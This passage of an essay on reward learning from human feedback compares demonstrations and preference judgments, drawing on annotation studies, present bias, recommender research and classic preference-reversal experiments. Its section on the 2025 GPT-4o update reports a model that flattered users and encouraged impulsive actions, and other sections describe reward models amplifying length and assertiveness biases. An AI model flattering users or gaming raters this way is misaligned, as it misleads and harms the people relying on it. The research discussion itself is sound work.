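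Brown and colleagues measured how often people misjudge which of two game recordings shows better play. They collected six answers from online workers for each pair, kept the most common one, and discarded ties and pairs for which most workers were unsure. The remaining answers matched the true scores only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. Their method still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games, so it could tolerate a good deal of error.

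A comparison also carries less information than a good demonstration. A choice between two clips gives at most one bit, whereas a flawless choice among 1,024 possible trajectories can give ten. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons taught the learner more when people chose very unreliably and demonstrations taught it more when they chose well, even if people were equally reliable at both. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) agree that demonstrating demands more of people than judging does, but they found that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed. The demonstrations did harm in a game that the demonstrator played poorly.

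Finally, viewers can only judge what they can see. Someone guiding a robot arm by hand feels how hard it presses on an object, and the robot's sensors can record that force, but a viewer may not notice it in a video. The standard rewards for the simulated robots used by Christiano and colleagues penalise large torques (turning forces) at the joints. They removed the penalty because people watching the clips could not see torques. If those forces matter, because they waste energy or wear out the motors, comparisons of video clips may never reveal it. Brown and colleagues kept the penalty for their simulated robots by adding it to the learned reward by hand.

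## Why do annotators often prefer a model's answer to a human-written one?

An annotator writing an example answer, like a person steering a robot arm, may lack the skill or patience to do it well. If annotators wrote exactly the answers they most like to read, a model that copied them perfectly would win about half of blind comparisons with their answers. Since 2020, several teams have found that models win more than half, and developers have taken this as a reason to collect fewer written answers. These results are weaker evidence that one person's writing and preferences conflict, because the people who judged the answers were usually not the people who wrote them.

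### Win rates from 2020 to 2023

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained some models only to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They trained others further on hired annotators' comparisons of summaries. Annotators preferred a small comparison-trained model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times its size. On a seven-point scale, annotators gave full marks to 45% of the summaries from a larger comparison-trained model. They gave full marks to 23% of the posters' summaries and 20% of those from an equally large imitation model, so imitation roughly reproduced the quality of the summaries it was trained on.

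In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Contractors demonstrated the task in a text-based browser, and contractors from the same pool compared answers. The model, trained to imitate the demonstrations, drafted 64 answers to each question and a reward model picked one, which is a large advantage over a person who writes a single answer. If the drafts and the human answers had the same range of quality and the reward model always picked the best draft, that draft would beat the human answer 64 times in 65. The chosen answers won 56% of the time. They also beat single drafts 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, these two figures imply that a single draft would have beaten the human answer only about 37% of the time.

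*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a test in which Anthropic gave its models less help. Freelance writers wrote near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers removed the last reply from each conversation and had two models write replациements. A reward model ranked 17 attempts from each model, and the researchers used the median one. Crowdworkers then ranked the models' replies against the writers'. The researchers advise caution about the results because many of the writers' prompts were easy and few of the conversations resembled real requests for help.

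Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used the Reddit summaries again in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one model on human comparisons and another on comparisons made by a separate language model, and evaluators ranked the resulting summaries.

| Project | Who wrote the human text | Who judged | Model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit posters | Hired annotators | 61% (small model), about 70% (larger model) |
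| Nakano and colleagues | Paid demonstrators | The same pool of contractors | 56% |
| Nakano and colleagues | Reddit users (top-voted answers) | New contractors | 69% |
| Anthropic | Freelance writers | Crowdworkers | 56% (helpful and harmless model), 51% (helpful-only model) |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit posters | Hired evaluators | 80% (human comparisons), 79% (AI comparisons) |

The models did much better against unpaid Reddit users than against people hired to write well. The models and judges also differed between projects, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the writers. But it gives some reason to suspect that the large win rates partly reflect which writers the models were compared with.

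### Why Meta stopped collecting written answers

Meta's researchers report in *Llama 2* (2023) that a fairly small set of carefully written answers improved their model more than millions of examples from outside sources. After collecting 27,540 of these answers, they checked 180 by hand against samples from the model they had trained on such answers. To their surprise, the samples were often as good as the human-written ones, so they stopped commissioning answers and put the effort into preference comparisons, eventually collecting more than 1.4 million.

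They expected a model trained on comparisons to outperform its annotators, for two reasons. First, annotators vary a lot in how well they write, and a model that imitates them learns their bad answers along with their good ones. Second, the ability of the best annotators limits what a model can learn by imitation, whereas people can judge work they could not produce, as they do with art.

The check on 180 answers compared the annotators with a model trained only to imitate them. It showed that the model had caught up with them, which is a good reason to stop paying for more demonstrations, but it could not show that training on comparisons would improve the model further.

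A model can also win by being more consistent than its annotators, even if it never writes anything better than their best work. Suppose the annotators write a good answer 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time, while the model always writes a good one. In 100 comparisons, both answers are good in 80, and if judges split those evenly, the model wins 40. It also wins the 20 against careless answers, so its win rate is 60%, which is higher than most of the win rates against paid writers. Nakano and colleagues similarly allow that even pure imitation might beat the demonstrators by being less noisy.

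Meta's decision belongs to a period when people, rather than other models, still wrote most of the example answers.

### Newer comparisons and professional writers

A stricter test compares models with professional writers and has professional writers judge the results. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers trained in American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which were which. The writers never saw their own excerpts.

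When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that they chose the human excerpt 82.7% of the time, in what appears to be an account of the same experiment with fewer lay judges. On writing quality, the general readers leaned toward the AI excerpts, choosing them 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

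The researchers then trained ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The trained writers now preferred the AI excerpts for quality about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%. In interviews, some of the writers were shaken to learn that they had chosen AI excerpts and doubted their own taste.

This second result complicates Meta's argument. Training on an author's books is imitation, and it turned a clear loss among expert judges into a modest win. ChatGPT had already been through preference training, so comparisons may have contributed. Still, a model can evidently surpass one group of writers by imitating a better group.

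The first round used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, so the experts' 82.7% preference for human writing may not hold against current models. But other experiments have also found a difference between expert and lay judges. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier experiments in which ordinary readers preferred AI text even to the work of canonical authors, including Shakespeare, while literary experts preferred professional writers to AI. Writing students judged AI text to be about equal to the work of other writing students.

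Annotators also tend to prefer models' everyday writing, but by smaller margins. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), evaluators compared a model's replies to positive online reviews with replies that people had written. The model won 50.0% of the comparisons, lost 38.7% and tied the rest. Such averages can hide large differences between judges. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators compared short extracts from human and AI tutoring without knowing which was which. One thought the AI was better at guiding the student step by step in 27 of 30 pairs, while another thought so in only 12.

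Annotators can prefer an AI answer even when they think it looks less human-written, so mistaking it for a person's writing is unlikely to explain the preference. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hundred annotators compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform, and said which looked more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. They judged the plain AI answers less human-written in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. The researchers caution that asking both questions on the same screen may have influenced the replies.

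### Is judging easier, or was the writing poor?

The most common explanation is that judging an answer is easier than writing one, just as judging the robot's backflip was easier than demonstrating it. This is surely true of some tasks, and it is consistent with the trained writers' verdict on the fine-tuned models. But the difference in effort can be small. In Nakano and colleagues' project, a demonstration took about 15 minutes, while a comparison took about 10 because annotators had to read two answers and check each claim against its sources. Two annotators comparing the same answers agreed only 73% of the time.

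Some of the human text was also a poor example of what annotators wanted. Stiennon and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested their models on CNN and Daily Mail news articles. Annotators gave the standard human-written summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave the first three sentences of each article, copied unchanged, an average of 6.23. Much of the difference came from length, but the copied sentences still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for it.

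The researchers reread 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which the annotator had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, often because it was meant for a reader who had already seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were originally highlights from the news sites, and researchers had later adopted them as reference summaries. Their writers may have done exactly what they intended, but for readers in a different position from the annotators.

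The Reddit texts have a similar problem. People who answer questions on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum offer original, simple explanations, and Nakano and colleagues note that many questions attract only a few low-effort answers. They consider the comparison with their own demonstrators fairer, because the demonstrators worked from nearly the same criteria as the judges. The model's win rate was 69% against the Reddit answers and 56% against the demonstrators. The demonstrators' closer match to the judges' criteria probably explains some of that difference, but the Reddit comparison also used different judges, gave them shorter instructions, and left out the sources.

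None of the early projects tested demonstrations against comparisons at equal cost. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest, while the demonstrations came free from Reddit. They say a fair test would have required annotators to spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality summaries, which the project could not afford. Some of the advantage they found for comparisons may therefore come from the care and supervision that went into collecting them, rather than from the type of feedback.

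### Length

Annotators may also be responding to surface features, and length is the easiest to check. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted annotators' choices from which system wrote each summary and how long the summaries were. They used it to estimate that, with summaries of equal length, the larger model's win rate against the Reddit posters would fall by about five points, to roughly 65%.

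Lee and colleagues found a bigger effect with a similar method. Their model trained on human comparisons beat an imitation model 73% of the time before adjusting for length and 61% afterwards, so the adjustment removed more than half of its margin over an even split. They adjusted only the comparisons between models, so the 79% and 80% win rates against human summaries may include a length effect of unknown size.

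These adjustments could remove too much, since longer summaries can cover more of the post, and annotators were supposed to reward coverage, among other things. An experiment by Stiennon and colleagues is more informative. People made small edits to improve summaries, and other annotators chose between the versions. They picked the improved version 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% when it was shorter. A reward model trained on annotators' comparisons had a stronger bias towards length, and gave the improved version a higher score less than two thirds of the time when it was shorter. Training can therefore amplify even a mild human preference for length.

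### Confidence and accuracy

A more worrying possibility is that judges prefer wrong answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 texts, mostly written by AI models, and another group rate their overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and statements that contradicted the material in the request lowered it much less.

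The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and themselves checked a sample of the answers for errors. Crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the models' ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Ratings for assertiveness and overall quality were correlated (r = .68), but the correlation doesn't show which influenced the other. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked for errors, and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

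Hosking and colleagues also found tentative evidence that training can amplify this bias. At the same rated quality, Llama 2's answers were more assertive than those of a model that had not been through reinforcement learning on human preferences. The two models differed in other ways, including size, so training may not explain the difference. Still, the result points to a possible drawback of Meta's decision, since a model that learns mainly from comparisons will also learn any flaws its judges fail to notice.

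This objection applies to some win rates more than others. Stiennon and colleagues knew that annotators on an earlier project had preferred summaries the researchers thought were poor, so they compared their own judgments with their annotators'. On the summaries behind the main win rates, the two groups agreed 73% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other on a similar task. In Nakano's project, annotators checked whether a quoted source supported each claim, and by that standard the model was about as accurate as the demonstrators. Relying on quoted sources makes fact-checking easier, but Nakano and colleagues warn that it also rewards a model for quoting whichever sources annotators will find convincing.

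### Did the same people write and judge?

In most of these projects, different people wrote the answers and judged them, so the disagreement may be between two groups rather than within one person. Reddit posters wrote the summaries that Stiennon's and Lee's annotators judged, and Anthropic recruited its writers separately from its crowdworkers.

Two projects come closer to comparing the same people's writing and judgments. Nakano's 56 contractors formed one pool, and the five most active supplied about half of all the data, so some of them may well have both written and judged answers, but the published figures don't separate those who did. In the creative writing experiment, the same 28 people did both. They preferred one another's work to that of the prompted models, so at that stage their judgments were consistent with their writing. They then preferred the fine-tuned models' work to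 one another's, but because nobody judged their own excerpt, even this result can't show that any one writer preferred the AI's version to their own.

Even if somebody ran that experiment and found that annotators preferred the model's answers to their own, this wouldn't be enough to show a systematic conflict between demonstrations and preferences. The annotators who write carelessly one time in five still write careful answers most of the time, and they prefer careful answers when they judge. Both types of feedback therefore favour care, and a learner can account for the lapses with a moderate β. The conflict would be systematic if someone regularly wrote short answers but regularly preferred long ones.

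The Reddit summaries may be an example. In Lee and colleagues' project, the model that imitated the posters wrote summaries averaging 132 characters, and the one trained on human comparisons averaged 161. A learner could infer from the posters' writing that brevity is good, and from the annotators' choices that more detail is better. But the posters were adding a line for people who could read the whole post, while Stiennon and colleagues, who collected the comparisons, had told annotators to value a summary that conveys the post to someone who can't read it. Neither team asked the posters which version they liked better.

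## Do people judge by standards they do not act on?

The Reddit posters and the annotators had different readers in mind, which may fully explain their disagreement. Alice, who praises avocado toast but eats cake, is harder to explain that way because she is choosing food for herself. Lack of skill doesn't explain her choice either, since eating toast takes none. She may be making an aspirational judgment, which means judging by the standard a person would like to meet rather than the one they act on. One well-studied reason for such a gap is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate outcomes.

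### Cake today and cake tomorrow

Suppose Alice gains 6 points of pleasure while she eats a slice of cake and loses 8 points later, through worse health and regret. Skipping the cake is worth 0. Alice counts anything that isn't happening right now at half its value.

| When Alice decides | Pleasure | Later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the table | 6 | 0.5 × −8 = −4 | +2 |
| A day ahead | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × −8 = −4 | −1 |

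She eats the cake when it is in front of her but rejects it a day ahead, because the pleasure is then in the future, like the harm, and no longer gets extra weight for being immediate. Both times, she correctly predicts how the cake will affect her.

Ordinary impatience would not produce this reversal. Suppose instead that everything loses half its value with each day of delay, and that the cost arrives the day after the cake. At the table, the total value of eating the cake is still +2. A day earlier it is 3 − 2 = +1, so Alice would eat the cake and also approve of eating it. Ericson and Laibson use "present-focused preferences" for the large class of models in which people favour immediate experience, and they note that such preferences need not be inconsistent over time. Eagerness for cake does not by itself show that someone holds a standard they fail to meet.

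If present-biased Alice eats the cake 88% of the time and rejects it in advance 73% of the time, a learner using the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 would infer a reward of +2 from her meals and −1 from her advance judgments. These estimates conflict systematically, and neither equals the −2 she would get by counting all moments equally, although the estimate from her advance judgments has the same sign and half the size.

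### Inferring a preference from temptation

A learner can try to build present bias into its human model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives after a delay d by

1 ÷ (1 + k × d)

where a larger k means a stronger pull towards the present. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, the values are $3.23 and $3.44, and the person plans to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind.

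The researchers simulated people walking to lunch through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A *naive* walker who prefers the café sets off by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A *sophisticated* walker foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts. The learner calculates how well many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise explain the observed walks.

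In one test, the walker ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. A learner whose model of humans left out present bias inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner, which allowed for present bias, assigned a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the café. The detour matters because someone who likes doughnuts best has no reason to walk further to avoid them.

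This is a modest result, since 0.59 is not far from even odds. Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) thought the walker preferred the café, which could easily be chance.

The detour may have other explanations, such as that the walker was heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. When people had no information about the walker's knowledge or earlier choices, they offered explanations like this more often than temptation. A separate group of 120 people, who had already seen the walker choose the café twice, rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. So a learner can sometimes detect an unmet standard from behaviour, but only with other evidence about what the person knows and likes.

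### Films for tonight and films for next week

People choose differently for later than for now. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose from 24 films, some highbrow (such as *Schindler's List*) and some lowbrow (such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*). For that night, 66% chose a lowbrow film, compared with 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that. Present bias may not account for the whole shift, because they also found that people who choose several items at once tend to pick a more varied mix.

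Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern among 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept a list of films they wanted, had three at home at a time and paid no late fees. They were choosing for the future when they added a film to the list, and for that evening when they picked one of the three to watch. The researchers had American volunteers rate how much each film was something people feel they should watch rather than something they want to watch.

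Over four months and 101,545 rentals, customers kept "should" films, such as documentaries, longer than "want" films, such as action films. They were also more likely to return two films in the reverse of their rental order if the first was more of a "should" film than the second. This effect was small. The probability of a reversal rose by 1.3% from a baseline of 12%, which is about one extra reversal in 77 pairs of films even if the 1.3% means percentage points.

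The difference in holding times shrank as customers gained experience. Milkman and colleagues argue that this is evidence against the idea that customers were sensibly saving documentaries for an evening when they had the energy, because they would have had no reason to stop waiting if it had been the best strategy.

In both film studies, people made real choices at both points in time. Even without any stated preferences, the Quickflix records would give a learner two conflicting sets of demonstrations from the same customers.

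### Crisps, salad and long sessions

Online platforms learn mostly from what people do in the moment, such as clicking, replying and watching. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could take this as a request for more, but the guest may hope the host will move the bowl elsewhere. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be welcome.

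Their mathematical model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 2 thinks ahead, and gets value from each post or video until it has had enough. System 1 reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before system 2 has a chance to leave. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q, and system 1 takes over with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". If v is the average value of an item to system 2 and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, then for anyone who visits at all

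expected number of items = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the time when system 2 is still interested and the second covers the time after it has had enough. Here are three cases with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
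| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five items to nine, but one nearly doubles the benefit and the other almost eliminates it. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which has happened. If it keeps raising p, sessions grow to ten items, where the benefit is zero. Beyond that, system 2 expects to lose by visiting, so the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit, even if the platform cares only about its users' happiness.

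The model doesn't measure how much real content resembles crisps. Kleinberg and colleagues also stipulate that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, which some would dispute. In their model, moreish content is not always bad for the user, since system 2 may also enjoy it more.

### Asking people about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people want what an engagement-based ranking shows them. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

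Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary). The conflict appeared only for political tweets, where they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. For politics, the algorithm seems to have favored what people respond to over what they say they want, but for the feed as a whole, people's responses and stated preferences roughly agreed.

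Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. We therefore shouldn't assume that people's stated preferences reflect their better nature. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and half of those came from the engagement ranking. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that users would have welcomed.

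Recommending what people wish they wanted also has measurable effects. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read various news articles and how much they would *ideally* want to. The researchers trained one recommender on each set of answers. They then gave new participants a single recommendation, and everyone read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen to. These are the results for the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders disagreed:

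| Measure | Actual-preference recommender | Ideal-preference recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off (out of 7) | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

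People were drawn to one kind of article and enjoyed it more, but they thought the other kind did them more good. Reading the article did little to change this view. However, they gave both judgments in one sitting, so the experiment can't show what they would have regretted a week later.

The reported benefits are also hard to interpret. The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual one was more likely to suggest a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. Someone who believes they ought to read about personal finance will probably also report that it made them better off, whether or not they save any money. Both answers may therefore reflect the same ideal, in which case the reported benefits are not independent evidence that following it helps.

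### A thumbs-up is also an act in the moment

Demonstrations do not always show people's impulses, nor do judgments always show their considered views. OpenAI saw this in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

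OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small trial with users went well, and OpenAI sided with the users. Its trials of this kind measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, all of which depend on how people react at the time.

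OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It also admitted there that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According to *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

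OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings. OpenAI also published no figures on how many users liked a flattering answer and later wished they had received a more candid one. But the mechanism is the same as in the cake example. If praise brings 6 points of pleasure now and bad advice takes away 8 points later, a present-biased user still gives the answer a thumbs-up.

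The examples so far fit into a table, with both feedback types on both sides of the divide:

| | Result arrives now | Result arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Eating the cake, watching an action film tonight | Renting a documentary, taking the long way round the doughnut shop |
| Judgment | Giving a flattering answer a thumbs-up | Rejecting tomorrow's cake |

A learner would therefore misinterpret the thumbs ratings if it assumed all judgments were reflective, and the rental list if it assumed all demonstrations were impulsive. It would do better to record when the person gave the feedback and when they would experience the result. If Alice were asked to compare cake with toast while both were on the table and she was about to eat whichever she chose, her answer should match what she eats at meals.

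Present bias also requires the person giving feedback to be the one who gets the pleasure. A paid annotator who compares two answers to a stranger's question about quitting a job doesn't receive the praise or live with the consequences. Annotators' comparisons should therefore suffer less from present bias than users' ratings do, though annotators have other weaknesses, such as trusting assertive answers too much.

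People's behaviour may also come to conflict with their stated preferences over many conversations with a chatbot. For instance, someone might say that a chatbot shouldn't act like a friend, then spend more time with one that does. In a talk called *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, the researcher Hannah Rose Kirk described ongoing work on such conflicts. She said they happen often, especially over AI systems' social abilities and in interactions that continue over time.

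### Are stated ideals only for show?

Alice may also praise toast only to impress her friends. Suppose the cake is worth +2 to her and she has no regrets about it, but admitting this in front of her friends would lose her 3 points of their respect. She eats the cake in private, where it is worth +2, and speaks against it in public, where the lost respect brings its value down to −1. Present bias produced the same numbers, so a learner that saw only her meals and her remarks could not tell the two explanations apart.

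It could tell the two explanations apart by changing the circumstances. If Alice is present-biased, she should still reject tomorrow's cake when nobody is listening, and admit to wanting cake when it is in front of her. If she is putting on a show, she should admit to wanting it in private and deny it in company, even with the plate in front of her.

The film experiments suggest that people don't always express ideals just to impress others. People who chose a highbrow film for next week were making a real choice, and Quickflix customers used one of their three places on documentaries that few of their friends would ever know about. They may still have been trying to impress themselves. Milli and colleagues' results are also hard to explain by a wish to look good to researchers, since users openly asked for tweets that attacked the other side, although asking for such tweets may look good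 among partisans.

People can also be sincere but mistaken. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) cites decades of psychological research in which people knew which option they preferred but often could not explain why. It recommends that platforms add stated preferences and other signs of people's psychological states to the behavioural data they already use, rather than rely on stated preferences alone.

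Khambatta and colleagues' experiment is more open to the objection that people were trying to look good, because they could say they would ideally read about personal finance without having to do it. The researchers suggest letting users control what a platform recommends, which could also test this objection. If people could privately choose their recommender for the next month, someone who only wanted to seem thoughtful would have little reason to choose one that gave finance tips. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since a person with sincere ideals might, like the naive walker, expect to resist stories about paternity scandals without the recommender's help.

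## How much does the answer depend on how the question is put?

Temptation or a wish to impress could explain why Alice's stated preferences differ from what she eats. Both explanations assume that she has a settled preference, which her words, her meals or both reveal. But people also contradict themselves without temptation or an audience, simply because the question takes a different form.

The classic experiments on this question are relevant to reward learning, although they did not involve teaching a machine. Asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison are both ways of asking people what they want, and they differ in some of the same ways as the questions in those experiments.

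### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of gambles with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

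The students chose the safe bet about half the time. When they did, they later set a higher selling price for the long shot in 83% of cases. When they chose the long shot, they set a higher price for the safe bet in only 6% of cases.

Noise alone can't explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which people have one true preference but sometimes misreport it, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If p is the share of cases in which people truly prefer the safe bet, the students' answers fit the model only if p × (1 − p) equals 0.295, which is impossible because the product never exceeds 0.25.

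Lichtenstein and Slovic also had 14 students play for real money. The students made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round, and 11 still reversed at least once. Their interview transcript describes one student who chose the safe bet all three times but finally priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Someone could sell this student the long shot for 550 points, take it back in exchange for the safe bet, which the student prefers, and then buy the safe bet for 400. The student would have lost 150 points, and the same trades could be repeated. Six of the 11 students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing how they could lose points this way, and two refused to change anything.

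Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. They think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it too little to account for the odds. One student defended a price by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, even though the chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

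In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this explanation by adding a sure sum of money to the choices. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. If they would also rather have $4.50 in cash than the long shot, their price for the long shot was too high by the standard of their own choices. Overpricing the long shot accounted for about two thirds of the reversals by itself. Only about a tenth came from people whose choices were inconsistent with each other, such as preferring the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $4.50, and $4.50 to the safe bet.

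Naming a price resembles giving a demonstration because the person has to produce a quantity instead of picking between two options. A driver, for instance, has to choose a speed, and may start from a conspicuous number such as the speed limit and adjust it too little for the conditions. Someone comparing two clips doesn't need a starting point.

### When the most important feature wins

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people about two road-safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people died on the roads each year. One programme would cut deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives.

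Other people saw the same problem with one of the costs missing, and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million for the programme that saved more lives implied that $55 million was too much and that they preferred the cheaper programme. Only 4% gave a figure that implied they preferred the programme that saved more lives, whereas most people who were asked to choose between the two accepted its extra cost of about $614,000 for each of the 70 additional lives saved.

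In the prominence effect, people choosing between two options tend to favour the one that is better on the feature they consider most important, while people adjusting a number to make the options equally attractive give more weight to the other features. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the finding to other kinds of question. Judgments of how strongly people prefer an option resemble choices, judgments of what it is worth in money resemble the number adjustments, and ratings fall in between.

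Driving is closer to adjusting a number, since a driver continually trades speed against distance, whereas comparing clips is a choice. If a driver considers safety more important than time, the prominence effect should make them pick the cautious clip more often than their own driving would suggest. This could produce the conflict in the lane-change example even if the driver knew exactly how they drove and didn't mind being a passenger.

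### Seeing one option or two

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries. Students who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades.

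Hsee's explanation is that the students knew what a grade of 4.9 meant but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot, and that seeing the candidates together made the difference in experience obvious. To test this, Hsee asked other students to price two CD players, one with less sound distortion and the other with room for more discs. All the students knew that less distortion was better, but only some learned the usual range of distortion.

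| Told the usual range of distortion? | How students saw the players | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Together | $228 | $204 |
| No | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | Separately | $222 | $177 |

One sentence of information was enough to remove the reversal.

People giving demonstrations are usually in the position of the students who saw only one player. A driver may not know whether the gap they leave is large or small until they see it next to a different one. If this causes part of the conflict, telling drivers the usual range of gaps before they set off should bring their demonstrations closer to their comparisons. Researchers could easily test this in a simulator.

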